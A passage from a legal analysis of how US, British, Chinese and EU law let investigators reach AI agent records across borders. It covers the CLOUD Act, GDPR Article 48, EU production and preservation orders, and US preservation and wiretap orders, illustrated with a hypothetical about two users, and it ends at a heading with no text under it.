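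Maria's provider can't use this procedure, because neither France nor the European Union has an executive agreement. The provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges consider a foreign country's laws out of respect for that country, and which the CLOUD Act leaves in place. But in *Aérospatiale* (1987), a dispute over evidence in France, the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over documents did not take away an American court's power to demand them. A judge must consider the European law but can still order disclosure.

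Maria also lacks a safeguard that a Londoner would have. A provider may tell a qualifying government, such as Britain's, that it has received a US demand for the content of one of that country's citizens or residents, even under a gag order. Britain could then protest. The Act gives providers no such permission to tell France.

### A US warrant for Maria's agent records

Suppose the stolen client list turns up at a firm in Lyon, and a federal prosecutor suspects that Maria passed it on. A judge finds probable cause and signs a warrant for her agent account. The provider keeps European accounts in a Frankfurt data center run by its Irish subsidiary, but engineers at the American parent can open them. Section 2713 therefore applies, and the warrant covers the same data as it would if the servers were in Ohio: Maria's prompts, her agent's memory and action log, its screenshots of her bank's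 website, and its copies of Dana's letters.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to those records. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The United States has such treaties with France and Ireland, but the prosecutor's warrant bypasses them. Article 48 does not affect the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, and lawyers disagree about how much that exception allows.

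The strict reading requires the provider to refuse and refer the prosecutor to the treaty. The looser reading allows the provider to comply on another ground, such as the exception for important reasons of public interest, but not on the warrant alone. The European Commission took roughly the looser position in a brief to the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case.

The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, also accepts that other grounds can apply but interprets them narrowly. A US warrant doesn't create a legal obligation under the GDPR, because only EU or national law can do that. A public interest counts only if EU or national law recognizes it. A provider might justify sending a few messages about the client list. Sending a whole agent account would be much harder to justify, because it includes facts about people who never used the service and Maria's clinic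 appointments, which get extra protection as health data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

An American judge would probably still enforce the warrant, because it names one account, the evidence matters to the case, and a treaty request to Ireland could take months. The provider would also have to show that a fine was a real risk, which is hard unless European regulators have already fined a company for obeying a US warrant. Maria's best arguments are that the treaty exists for exactly this situation and that she has never lived in the United States. If the judge rejects them, the provider has to choose between contempt of court at home and a possible fine in Europe. Most companies would obey the US court, because it has jurisdiction over their headquarters.

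Microsoft came close to conceding this in June 2025, when a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, its legal affairs director in France. Under oath, he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement, though he said they never had. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026), a Canadian policy report, treats his answer as final proof that no contract or server location puts data beyond US reach. That is a fair conclusion about what the law allows, but the testimony is much weaker evidence of how often American investigators use the power.

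### Whether a European host or provider helps

Storing an agent's data on a European server does little to protect it from US demands if an American company runs the server. Using a European company can protect it much more, but only if no American company handles the same data.

| Arrangement | Can a US warrant reach Maria's records? |
|---|---|
| American provider, servers in Frankfurt | Yes, if the American company controls them |
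| French provider with no US business | No; the prosecutor must ask France for help |
| French provider with a US office or many US customers | Possibly |
| French provider that rents servers from an American cloud company | Yes, through the cloud company, though encryption may make the copy useless |
| French provider that rents an American company's model | Yes, for whatever the model company has logged |

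In the third row, the prosecutor must first persuade a court that the French company does enough business in the United States for American courts to have authority over it. Congress expected such cases, because the procedure for objecting to a demand expressly covers foreign providers.

A customer is least likely to notice the arrangement in the last row. A French start-up's agent might run on servers in Lyon, but each time it reads a letter from Dana, it may send the text to an American developer's model. The developer may then keep the text in its abuse-monitoring logs. Even if those logs identify only the start-up, the prosecutor could look for a phrase from the letter.

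European governments have responded by limiting which companies can host sensitive public data. France's SecNumCloud certification restricts non-European ownership of cloud services. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the EU proposed on June 3, would rank cloud services in four tiers, under standards that American companies can't meet because of the CLOUD Act. These rules concern government work, so if Maria interprets for the French foreign ministry, they might protect an agent the ministry gives her, but not the one she pays for herself.

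A business customer of an American provider has some protection too. Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself where they can, so the company would know about the demand and could object. Daskal wants Congress to write that policy into law.

### Foreign orders to American companies

The second half of the CLOUD Act deals with the reverse problem, foreign governments seeking data held by American companies. If a French detective is investigating a theft in Lyon with a French victim and a French suspect, but the suspect's messages are with an American company, US law generally forbids the company to give them to France. Richard Salgado, who ran Google's law enforcement team for 13 years, told Congress that a violation can be a felony. In *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2025), he wrote that frustrated governments responded by arresting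 the companies' local staff or drafting laws to make them store data locally.

The Act lifts the ban for countries that sign an executive agreement with the United States. The attorney general, with the secretary of state's consent, must certify that the country's law protects privacy and civil liberties, and no court may review that judgment. Each agreement must include these limits on the foreign government's orders:

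- An order must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or other identifier, and rest on credible facts. A reverse search would be hard to fit within this.
- A court or other independent authority must be able to review it.
- The government may not intentionally target US persons or anyone in the United States, or target a foreigner in order to learn about them.
- It may not use an order to infringe freedom of speech, or issue one on behalf of the US government.
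- A wiretap must have a fixed duration, and investigators may use one only if a less intrusive method wouldn't work.

American officials do not review individual orders before the company answers them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) notes. Salgado proposes that foreign governments send a copy of each order to the United States, which would have a short time to object. An order gets its force only from the foreign country's law, so a provider willing to face the consequences there can decline it.

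Only two CLOUD Act agreements are in force. The US signed one with Britain in 2019, which took effect in 2022, and one with Australia in 2021, which took effect in 2024, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Talks with the EU began in 2019 and resumed in 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources*. Daskal reported that these talks and those with Canada had stalled by March 2026. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes the EU negotiations as frozen after political events that year. Balsillie Papers urges Canada to suspend its talks, arguing that an agreement would let American investigators obtain Canadian data under standards that Canada's constitution would not allow.

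The Justice Department has published figures for the first two years of the British agreement, which Salgado (2025), in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement*, analyzed:

| Orders to October 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| British orders under the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly wiretaps | 20,105 |
| British production orders for stored data | 37 |
| American requests to British companies | 63 |

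Britain credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tons of drugs in the first half of 2024. The report did not disclose what share of the orders produced anything useful, or how many Americans' messages Britain collected in the process. British interception warrants need approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner, so Balsillie Papers overstates the case when it calls this access to data "without individualized judicial authorization". But one warrant can sometimes cover a group of people, so concern about the scale of collection is reasonable.

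The low American figure should reassure Europeans less than Salgado thinks, because Britain has few providers with customers around the world and American investigators don't need an agreement to get Europeans' data from American companies. The 63 requests don't include any warrants like the one Maria's provider received.

Britain would use a production order to get an agent's stored records, and it used only 37 of those. However, the agreement covers these orders and could affect Maria even though she is French. British police investigating a fraud in London could order her American provider to disclose her records, because the ban on targeting protects only US persons and people in the United States. Britain must generally notify the country where the person lives, with exceptions for secrecy. British police could therefore get Maria's agent records from the United States more easily than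 a French detective using the treaty, though the EU's new production orders now give French investigators another route.

Dana has more protection. Britain can't target her account, or target Maria to learn about her. Britain would still receive any of Dana's letters in Maria's file, but would have to delete or seal what was irrelevant to serious crime. It could pass the letters' content to American authorities only if they related to significant harm, such as terrorism or major fraud.

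Britain also tried to make Apple weaken the encryption of its users' backups. Salgado warned that if Apple had complied, Britain could have used the agreement to collect readable copies. Daskal wants Congress to forbid using agreements in this way.

### Agents run by Chinese companies

In a cable of November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by December 19. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), they were to stress that the Act has legal safeguards, that other countries have similar rules, and that China's laws, unlike the Act, compel companies to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal.

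The most relevant Chinese laws are the National Intelligence Law of 2017 and the Data Security Law of 2021. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Article 35 of the Data Security Law lets the police and state security agencies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crime after "strict" approval procedures, and it requires companies to cooperate. Companies that refuse can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

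Many Western governments read Article 7 as a standing duty to hand over anything the agencies ask for. But a legal opinion that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that the law doesn't oblige companies to plant backdoors in their equipment and doesn't extend to their foreign subsidiaries. China's foreign ministry also denies that the government makes companies collect data abroad in violation of local law.

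Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, accepts part of the narrow reading, since the National Intelligence Law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work but sets no clear penalty for declining to help. But he thinks the wording matters little in practice because the authorities have other ways to make a company comply. Donald Clarke of George Washington University criticized the Zhong Lun opinion on similar grounds. Their view is the most convincing, because a Chinese company might be right about Article 7 and still have no independent court to turn to.

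If Maria used a Chinese company's agent and the company kept her records in China, Article 35 would clearly cover them. If a subsidiary kept them in Singapore, it would be less clear whether the article applied, but staff in China might still be able to open them, and the parent company would be under the same pressure. An American prosecutor would also face Article 36 of the Data Security Law, a Chinese counterpart to the GDPR's Article 48. Article 36 forbids organizations in China to give foreign police or courts data stored there without official approval.

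Rubio's contrast holds for ordinary warrants, since an American judge approves each one and the provider can appeal. It is weaker for Section 702, under which no judge approves Maria as a target. However, she can complain to a special American court, and Chinese law offers her nothing comparable.

### Dana and Maria under the three systems

| Question | US warrant for records stored abroad | British order under the agreement | Demand to a Chinese provider |
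|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand the records? | Federal, state or local investigators in the US | British police and intelligence agencies, for serious crime | Police and state security agencies |
| Who approves, and on what standard? | A judge, on probable cause | A minister and a judicial commissioner for a wiretap; a judge for stored data | Officials, under internal procedures |
| Which agent records does it reach? | All that the provider controls | Stored records, and messages as they pass | Probably all that the provider holds |
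| Whose data does it cover, and where? | Either woman's, in any country | Maria's, with Dana's letters in it; not Dana's account | Either woman's, most clearly if it is in China |
| Does anyone tell the user, and who can object? | The provider may tell her unless a judge forbids it; the provider can object | Usually nobody tells her; the provider can object | Probably nobody tells her; the provider has no independent court to go to |

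If Maria learns that her provider obeyed the American warrant, she can complain to the French data protection authority, which would probably refer the matter to the Irish regulator because the subsidiary is in Ireland. The Irish regulator could fine the provider or order it to change how it handles such demands, but it could not make the prosecutor in Ohio return her records.

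## The EU e-evidence rules

An American prosecutor can send Maria's provider a warrant. Until August 18, 2026, a prosecutor in Lyon, where Maria lives, had no equally direct way to get her data on the same suspicion about the stolen client list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) began to apply on that date. It created the European Production Order, which requires a provider to hand over stored data, and the European Preservation Order, which requires a provider to keep data until a demand for it arrives.

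Before then, the prosecutor could ask another state for help, through a treaty or through a European Investigation Order, which judicial authorities in one EU country send to those in another. According to the Regulation's preamble, this often takes so long that leads disappear. The prosecutor could also ask the company directly, and some American companies voluntarily provided account details but not content. If Maria had deleted a conversation, OpenAI's 90-day period for clearing its copy might have ended before either route produced anything.

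A companion law, Directive 2023/1544, requires providers that serve EU customers to name an office or representative in the EU to receive orders, according to the European Parliament's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* (2023). An order sent to an Irish office covers the provider's records wherever they are stored, including in the United States. Denmark does not take part in these rules. The orders apply only to cross-border cases, so a French prosecutor seeking records from a French provider still uses French law.

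### How a European Production Order works

The Regulation sorts stored data into four categories, which determine who must approve an order and for which crimes.

| Category | What it covers | Who must approve | For which crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | Name, address, payment details, type of service, registration details | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| Data requested only to identify the user | IP addresses, with the related ports and times | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
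| Traffic data | Source, destination, time and duration of an interaction; logins; device location | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and a few others |
| Content data | All other digital data, such as text, images and sound | A judge | The same |

The few others are terrorism offenses, and payment fraud, child sexual abuse and hacking offenses committed with a computer system. Police may draft an order, but someone listed in the third column has to validate it. If a life is in immediate danger and nobody is available to validate an order for either of the first two categories, police can send it and seek approval within 48 hours. They can do this only if national law allows it in domestic cases.

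Every order must be necessary and proportionate, and it must concern a specific crime that has already happened. An authority can issue an order only if it could have issued a similar one in a domestic case. The Regulation sets no common standard like probable cause, so how much suspicion a judge requires depends on national law.

The provider receives a certificate, a standard form that names the user, the data and the offense. The provider must normally send the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The certificate leaves out the summary of the case and the reasons the order is proportionate, so the provider can check that the form is complete but can't judge whether the demand is fair.

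The authorities in the state where the provider has its office do get the summary and the reasons, if the issuing authority has to notify them. It must do so for traffic and content data, unless it reasonably believes that the crime took place in its own country and that the person lives there. The notified state has ten days to refuse, while the provider preserves the data and waits. It can refuse if:

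- legal privilege, an immunity or a press-freedom rule protects the data;
- in exceptional situations, handing over the data would clearly violate a fundamental right;
- a court has already dealt with the person for the same crime;
- the act isn't a crime there, unless it belongs to one of 32 listed types, such as fraud or murder, and carries at least three years in the issuing state.

In an emergency, the provider hands over the data without waiting to see whether the notified state objects. That state has 96 hours to object, and if it does, the issuing authority must delete the data or restrict its use.

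The issuing authority must tell the person whose data it requested about the order and how to challenge it, but it may delay or omit this notice, for example to protect the investigation. The user can challenge the order in the issuing state's courts on its necessity and proportionality as well as its legality. The certificate instructs the provider not to tell the user "in any event", whereas an American company that receives a warrant may tell its user unless a judge forbids it.

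If a provider doesn't comply, the issuing authority can ask the provider's state to enforce the order. The provider may object that the wrong authority approved it, that the Regulation doesn't cover the service or that it no longer has the data, among other things. It can't object on fundamental rights grounds, though the enforcing state can refuse on those grounds. Fines can reach 2% of worldwide annual revenue. A provider that complies in good faith is not liable to users for the consequences, though its data protection duties still apply, so complying is usually safest.

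### How a European Preservation Order works

A judge or prosecutor can issue a preservation order for any category of data and any crime. The provider must keep the data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. If the authority requests the data within that time, the provider must keep the data until it can hand it over. The request can be a production order, a European Investigation Order or a treaty request.

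The EU preservation rules are stricter than the American ones, which require no approval from a judge or prosecutor and allow data to be held for up to 180 days. But EU authorities don't have to notify another state of a preservation order, and the Regulation requires them to inform the user only when they order the data produced. If the prosecutor ordered a copy of Maria's agent's memory preserved and then dropped the case, Maria might never find out.

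Neither order covers data that the provider stores after receiving it, so neither works as a wiretap. Neither obliges a provider to decrypt anything.

### Whether the rules cover an agent's provider

The European Union's definition of a service provider covers email, calling and messaging companies. It also covers online services that let users communicate with each other, and those that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of the service. The preamble excludes services where customers can communicate only with the company, and services where storage isn't essential, such as online legal or accounting advice.

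A chatbot that forgot everything after each session might be excluded on those grounds. An agent like a dot is much harder to exclude, because it has a cloud computer for its files, remembers its user and keeps a list of completed tasks. Maria's agent needs its stored records to pick up on Friday where it stopped on Monday. That weakens any argument by the provider that she pays for work and that the files are a by-product, as they are for an accountant.

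The provider can draw a slightly better argument from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission has said that ChatGPT fits the Act's definition of an online search engine, which isn't obviously a storage service. However, that label depends on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, so it has little bearing on what an agent stores. The Government of Ireland leaves each provider to assess whether the e-evidence rules cover its services, so the question may not reach a court until a provider refuses an order.

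Three details matter for agents:

- The definition excludes financial services. The prosecutor can't use a production order to get statements from Maria's bank, but can use one to get the transactions that her agent copied.
- An order should normally go to the company that decides how to use the data. If a start-up runs Maria's agent on a rented model, that is probably the start-up. The prosecutor can go to the model's developer instead if approaching the start-up might harm the investigation, and can tell the developer to keep quiet.
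- If the French foreign ministry gives Maria an agent that runs on an outside company's systems, only French authorities can use these orders to get its records from that company.

### Sorting an agent's records into the four categories

Content data includes everything that isn't subscriber or traffic data. This definition avoids many of the problems that agent records cause under the Stored Communications Act. A memory entry is content whether or not anyone sent it, and so is a reasoning trace if the provider has stored it.

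| Record | Most likely category | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, screenshots, copied mail | Content | Little |
| Memory and reasoning traces | Content | Little |
| Action log: search terms, text typed, files opened | Content | The certificate lists "logfiles" under traffic data |
| Action log: tools used, times, purchases | Traffic | The same entry may also hold content |
| Telemetry: IP addresses | Identifying data or traffic | It depends on why the prosecutor wants them |
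| Telemetry: session times, location, tools called | Traffic | Device details from registration are subscriber data |
| List of connected accounts | Traffic or content | A prosecutor might call it subscriber data |
| Saved logins | Content, if read literally | The definition of subscriber data excludes passwords |

The distinction between traffic data and content matters less under the EU rules than in the United States, because an order for either requires a judge's approval and a serious crime. A French prosecutor would need the same approval to see when Maria's agent used each tool as to read her conversations.

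The more important doubtful cases involve data that might fall into the two categories a prosecutor can approve alone. An IP address is identifying data if the prosecutor only wants to know who the user is, and traffic data if the aim is to learn where the user went or whom they contacted. The prosecutor states the aim, and nobody outside the issuing state has to check it.

A prosecutor might also ask which apps Maria has linked to her agent, arguing that the list is subscriber data, which includes the type of service and the technical details of registration. If the list includes a clinic's booking system, it reveals something about her health. The better reading is that linking an account is part of using the service, so the request should require a judge's approval.

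The rules are harder to apply to reverse searches. An order must identify a user or account, unless its only purpose is to find out who the user is. In a case like the one in Maine, a prosecutor could ask for the name behind the account that entered a particular prompt and describe this as a request for subscriber data. The provider would have to search other people's conversations to answer. Such a request should therefore need a judge's approval, but the Regulation doesn't clearly require it. A demand to identify everyone who had asked a common question would probably fail the proportionality test.

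### A French order for Maria's agent records

Suppose the prosecutor in Lyon suspects Maria of handling stolen property, which carries up to five years in prison in France. A US company with an Irish establishment provides her agent. The prosecutor signs an order for her account and payment details and sends the certificate to the Irish establishment. A judge then approves a second order for her conversations, action log and memory from the month when the list disappeared.

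The prosecutor does not notify Ireland of either order. The first is for subscriber data, which never requires notice. The second falls under the exception for crimes committed in France by people who live there. If Maria lived in Brussels, the prosecutor would have to notify Ireland of the second order, and the Irish authorities could examine it.

The provider sends the records to Lyon within ten days, unless US law prevents it. They include Dana's letters and whatever Maria's agent has concluded about Dana. The prosecutor must inform "the person whose data are being requested", which most naturally means Maria. Dana could argue that her letters contain her data too, but she would first have to find out about the order.

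Dana's own account should be out of reach, because the Regulation covers only services offered in the EU. She uses it from Ohio, under a contract with the American company, and a weekend in Lyon probably doesn't change that. The prosecutor would have to ask the United States for those records. An American prosecutor also can't have a French colleague issue a production order to help with an American case, because the Regulation bars using its orders to fulfill another country's request for legal assistance.

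Maria's lawyer can also request an order, since the Regulation lets suspects do so within national rules on defense rights. The order might produce a memory entry that Maria can't view herself, showing that her agent filed the list without her knowledge.

### If US law forbids the disclosure

The Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving content to foreign governments, and France has no agreement that lifts the ban. Article 17 of the Regulation sets out what happens next:

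1. The provider has ten days to object and explain which foreign law forbids the disclosure. The mere fact that the data is stored abroad isn't enough.
2. The prosecutor reviews the order. If the prosecutor wants to uphold it, a French court must decide, and the provider preserves the data in the meantime.
3. The court checks whether US law applies to this case and really prohibits the disclosure. If it doesn't, the order stands.
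4. If it does, the court weighs the two countries' interests. It must give particular weight to the interests that US law protects and to the links between the case and each country. It also considers the provider's ties to the United States, the seriousness of the crime and the penalties the provider could face.

In Maria's case the links are mostly to France, where she lives and where the alleged handling took place. The main link to the United States is the victim, Dana's employer. A French court would probably uphold the order, so the provider would have to break one country's law or the other's. If the court lifted the order, the prosecutor could have the data preserved and ask for it through the treaty. Participants in a May 2026 workshop that DFRLab describes doubted that Article 17 would solve much, since it gives judges a list of factors but no rule for ranking most of them. No case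 law yet shows how courts will apply the article.

The provider may also find it hard to prove that US law forbids the disclosure. The US ban mainly covers content, so the provider can usually send account details and telemetry. If the Irish subsidiary holds Maria's records, the provider must also show that the ban applies to a company in Ireland. And if American courts decided that the Stored Communications Act does not cover AI companies, the ban would not apply to the provider. That ruling would weaken Dana's protection at home and also make it easier for France to get Maria's conversations.

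### The EU–US talks

The EU and the United States opened formal talks on September 26, 2019, on an agreement that could lift the ban, and both sides wanted to finish quickly (Wahl, *E-Evidence*, 2020). After a long pause, officials planned to meet again in Stockholm in March 2023 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and European Commission Announces Resumption of U.S. and EU Negotiations*). Both governments had a reason to continue because the existing treaty can't cope with the volume of requests (Lawfare).

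Participants in the DFRLab workshops thought the talks, which are now frozen, were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025. They considered the remaining technical problems solvable and blamed the freeze on a lack of American interest and a loss of trust, including over Washington's demands for Greenland. A joint meeting of justice ministers planned for late June 2026 disappeared from the public calendar. Microsoft, which has an interest in an agreement, funded the DFRLab paper and sent representatives to the workshops, but Daskal had independently reported by March that the talks had stalled.

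Until there is an agreement, American companies that can't lawfully send content will probably refer European prosecutors to the treaty, the slow route the Regulation was meant to replace.

### The first months

The orders became available before many governments were ready. In March 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported fully putting the Directive into national law. Ireland, where most of the large foreign technology companies have their EU offices, passed its law on July 15, about a month before the orders became available. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) notes that companies there hold a large amount of data relevant to other countries' investigations.

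Portugal published its law on August 20, two days after the start date. The law made the telecoms regulator ANACOM responsible for enforcement and gave providers six months to name someone to receive orders, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). The six months matter because, under the Regulation, prosecutors must normally send orders to the named office or representative and can use another of the provider's EU offices only in emergencies.

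Orders and data are supposed to travel through a network of linked national computer systems. The duty to use it begins one year after the Commission adopts the technical rules, which were due by August 18, 2025. Until then, prosecutors can use other secure channels, including the portals that large companies already run for police requests. DFRLab cites research from June that found unresolved problems with the network's capacity and security.

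Before the rules took effect, Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, warned about differences between national systems, the effect of notifications on deadlines, and technical limits that providers had reported, according to Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues related to notifications*. It is harder to tell how ready providers are. Six days after the rules took effect, Judge-Raza's *EU e-Evidence* (2026) was still advising American companies on what to prioritize. Handsche's *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours* (2026) addressed the same question at a network operators' conference in November. Large companies with legal teams that already answer police requests should find the ten-day deadline manageable. A start-up with a popular agent and no night staff might not meet the eight-hour one, and under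 the Regulation, authorities must take this into account when they consider fining the smallest companies.

Member states must collect statistics on orders, refusals and response times, but the Commission's first combined report isn't due until June 2028. DFRLab wants the reports to give a separate count of cases in which an American company refuses an order because of US law.

### Faster evidence and fewer checks

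Prosecutors mainly want speed. Eurojust's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* lists the volume of requests and the patchwork of laws among the main obstacles. Eurojust has opened a hub to help prosecutors with the new orders, arguing that nearly all serious organized crime leaves digital traces. Cybercrime prosecutors met on November 26 and 27 to discuss how they are adapting, according to Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026). The case for speed is strong for agent records, because a user can delete them and the company may then clear them within weeks. But the preservation order by itself addresses much of that problem, so speed is a weaker argument for also removing the other state's review.

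Critics focus on that review. Alexandersson (2026), in the article *Nu kan utländska myndigheter begära ut din persondata* on a Swedish digital rights site, objects that Swedish companies must now carry out foreign orders, sometimes over acts that are legal in Sweden and often without Swedish authorities knowing. He thinks it is perhaps a little naive to assume that every EU country respects the rule of law.

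He is right about how the rules work. For subscriber data, no other state checks whether the act is a crime there. For content, the exception for local residents removes that check in many ordinary cases. Suppose helping a friend get an abortion carries three years in prison where a user lives but is legal where her agent's provider has its office. If she asked her agent to find a clinic and book the train, a judge in her own country could order the provider to hand over the conversation and the action log. The provider's state would see the order only if the provider resisted, and even then it could not refuse on the ground that the act is legal there.

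Defenders of this exception usually argue that a purely domestic case shouldn't need foreign approval just because the provider chose an office in Dublin. That is persuasive when the domestic courts are independent. Notifying the provider's state of every content order would protect people whose courts aren't independent, but it would send a large share of Europe's orders to Ireland, which might not have the staff to read them.

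### Dana and Maria under the EU rules

| Question | Dana, in Ohio | Maria, in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand the records? | Probably nobody under these rules | Judicial authorities in any participating EU country, in a criminal case |
| Who approves, and on what standard? | Not applicable | A judge for traffic and content; a judge or prosecutor for identity; the order must be necessary and proportionate |
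| Which agent records does it reach? | None from her own account | All stored records, if the provider is covered and US law doesn't block disclosure |
| Whose data does it cover, and where? | Her letters and facts about her in Maria's account | Her account, wherever the provider stores it |
| Does anyone tell the user, and who can object? | Probably nobody tells her | The issuing authority must, but may delay or omit it; she can go to court in the issuing state, and the provider can object on limited grounds |

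## Orders to keep records, monitor an agent in real time or weaken its protection

European production orders and American warrants for stored data reach only what a provider already has, but other orders can change what it has. A court can tell a company to keep records it would have deleted, a judge can let investigators collect an agent's records as the agent creates them, and a government can try to make a company weaken protections that prevent the company itself from reading data.

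### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The best-known order to keep records came from a civil lawsuit between private parties. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether chats that users deleted were especially likely to contain copied articles.

On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. Days later she refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI argued in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people without evidence that this was necessary, would be hard to carry out, and conflicted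 with European data protection law. The senior judge on the case, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection, noting that OpenAI's terms of service let it keep data to meet legal requirements, as Dataconomy reports.

The two sides then negotiated an end to the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang signed on October 9, let OpenAI resume deleting chats as of September 26. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving output from certain accounts that both sides had agreed on. OpenAI describes the remaining copy as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data" that only a small legal and security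 team can open. The copy probably starts in April because chats that users deleted that month were still awaiting final deletion when the order arrived.

The order lasted only four and a half months, but it was far broader than the preservation requests police can make on their own under § 2703(f), which freeze a particular account's existing records for up to 180 days. It stopped future deletions across most of ChatGPT, even though the news organizations that obtained it suspected no particular user.

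If a similar order had been in force when Dana deleted her flight conversation on March 1, the provider would still have it long after its usual 90 days ran out at the end of May. The civil order wouldn't entitle a prosecutor to read the conversation, but a warrant for Dana's account covers whatever the provider holds, including the preserved copy. OpenAI says it can use the 2025 data only to meet legal obligations, and answering a valid warrant is a legal obligation.

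It is harder to tell how much of an agent's file such an order would require the provider to keep. The phrase "output log data" fits the agent's replies and probably the steps it wrote in its action log. It fits screenshots badly. Memory entries are uncertain too, because the model writes them but the provider may not keep them in a log. Deleting a conversation is still worthwhile, because usually no such order is in force. But Dana can't treat a company's retention period as a guarantee, and she might learn of an order only from the news.

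### What a US wiretap order requires

The Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968 and extended to electronic communications in 1986, governs the collection of messages in transit. Its requirements are stricter than those for a stored-data warrant.

| | Warrant for stored records | Wiretap order |
|---|---|---|
| What a judge must find | Probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime | Probable cause that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a crime the Act covers, and that the tap will pick up messages about it |
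| Other methods | Police needn't have tried any | They must have failed, look unlikely to work or be too dangerous |
| Period | Usually records that already exist | Up to 30 days, which a judge can renew |
| Irrelevant material | Police take the records and sort them afterwards | Police must keep the collection of unrelated messages to a minimum |
| Notice from the government | The Stored Communications Act requires none | Usually within 90 days after the tap ends, though a judge can postpone it |

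For typed messages and other data, a federal prosecutor can apply for an order in a case involving any federal felony, including theft of trade secrets. For speech, the crime must be on a list and a senior Justice Department official must approve the application. The Act also excludes illegally intercepted speech from evidence, but not illegally intercepted text, so Dana would have a stronger remedy if she talked to her agent than if she typed.

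Investigators have to show much less to collect non-content data in real time. A government lawyer certifies that the data is relevant to an investigation, and the judge must then sign an order lasting up to 60 days. Such an order would let the FBI see when Dana's agent was active and from which IP addresses. The argument from *Chatrie* that some non-content records should require a warrant applies here too, most clearly to location data.

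To get a wiretap order, investigators must show that other methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. This rule could make wiretaps of agents hard to justify. An agent stores nearly everything it does, so a judge can ask why the FBI doesn't wait a week and get the same records with a warrant. The FBI would need a good reason, such as a crime about to happen or a user who deletes every conversation.

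### When collecting each new step becomes an interception

The Wiretap Act defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question require this to happen during transmission, so reading an email stored on a server isn't interception. This test is hard to apply to an agent because the provider transmits, stores and acts on a user's request almost simultaneously. If storage ended the Act's protection, investigators could copy every step a moment after it happened and never need a wiretap order.

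Two courts have resisted that result. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), a tax officer secretly set his supervisor's email program to forward him a copy of every message. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that this was interception, even though a server made the copies as the messages arrived. In *Facebook v. State* (2023), New Jersey police obtained warrants for everything two users would write over the next 30 days, which Facebook could deliver about every 15 minutes. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the police needed a wiretap order, because collection this close to real time was the functional equivalent of a wiretap.

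Suppose that on April 1 the FBI wants to follow Dana's agent for a month:

- If it waits until April 30 and gets a warrant for the month's records, it is collecting stored data.
- If the provider sends it a copy of each step as the agent takes it, that is interception on almost any reading.
- If a warrant signed on April 1 tells the provider to send the new records every evening, courts could disagree. The records are in storage by evening, but the judge has approved the collection of things Dana hasn't yet said.

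The New Jersey reasoning should also apply to the evening deliveries, since police could otherwise avoid the stricter rules by accepting a short delay. A simple test would be whether the order covers records that don't exist when the judge signs it. Federal courts haven't adopted that test, and the New Jersey ruling binds only that state.

Dana's message, the airline's page on its way to the browser and the note to Maria are all clearly communications in transit. The agent's lookups in its own memory may not be, for the same reason as under the Stored Communications Act, but the FBI would still see much of that memory because the agent repeats it in its replies.

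The Act also has an exception that lets police listen in without an order if one party to the conversation consents. If a court regarded the provider as the other party to Dana's conversations with her agent, the provider could give that consent. Courts hearing private suits under a similar California law have disagreed about whether a company that supplies a website's chat tool is a party to the chat or an eavesdropper. The exception is hard to apply to Dana's note to Maria, which the company only carries. It is a more serious threat to the privacy of her conversations with the agent, because only the company's software answers her.

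### The FBI and the microphone in the car

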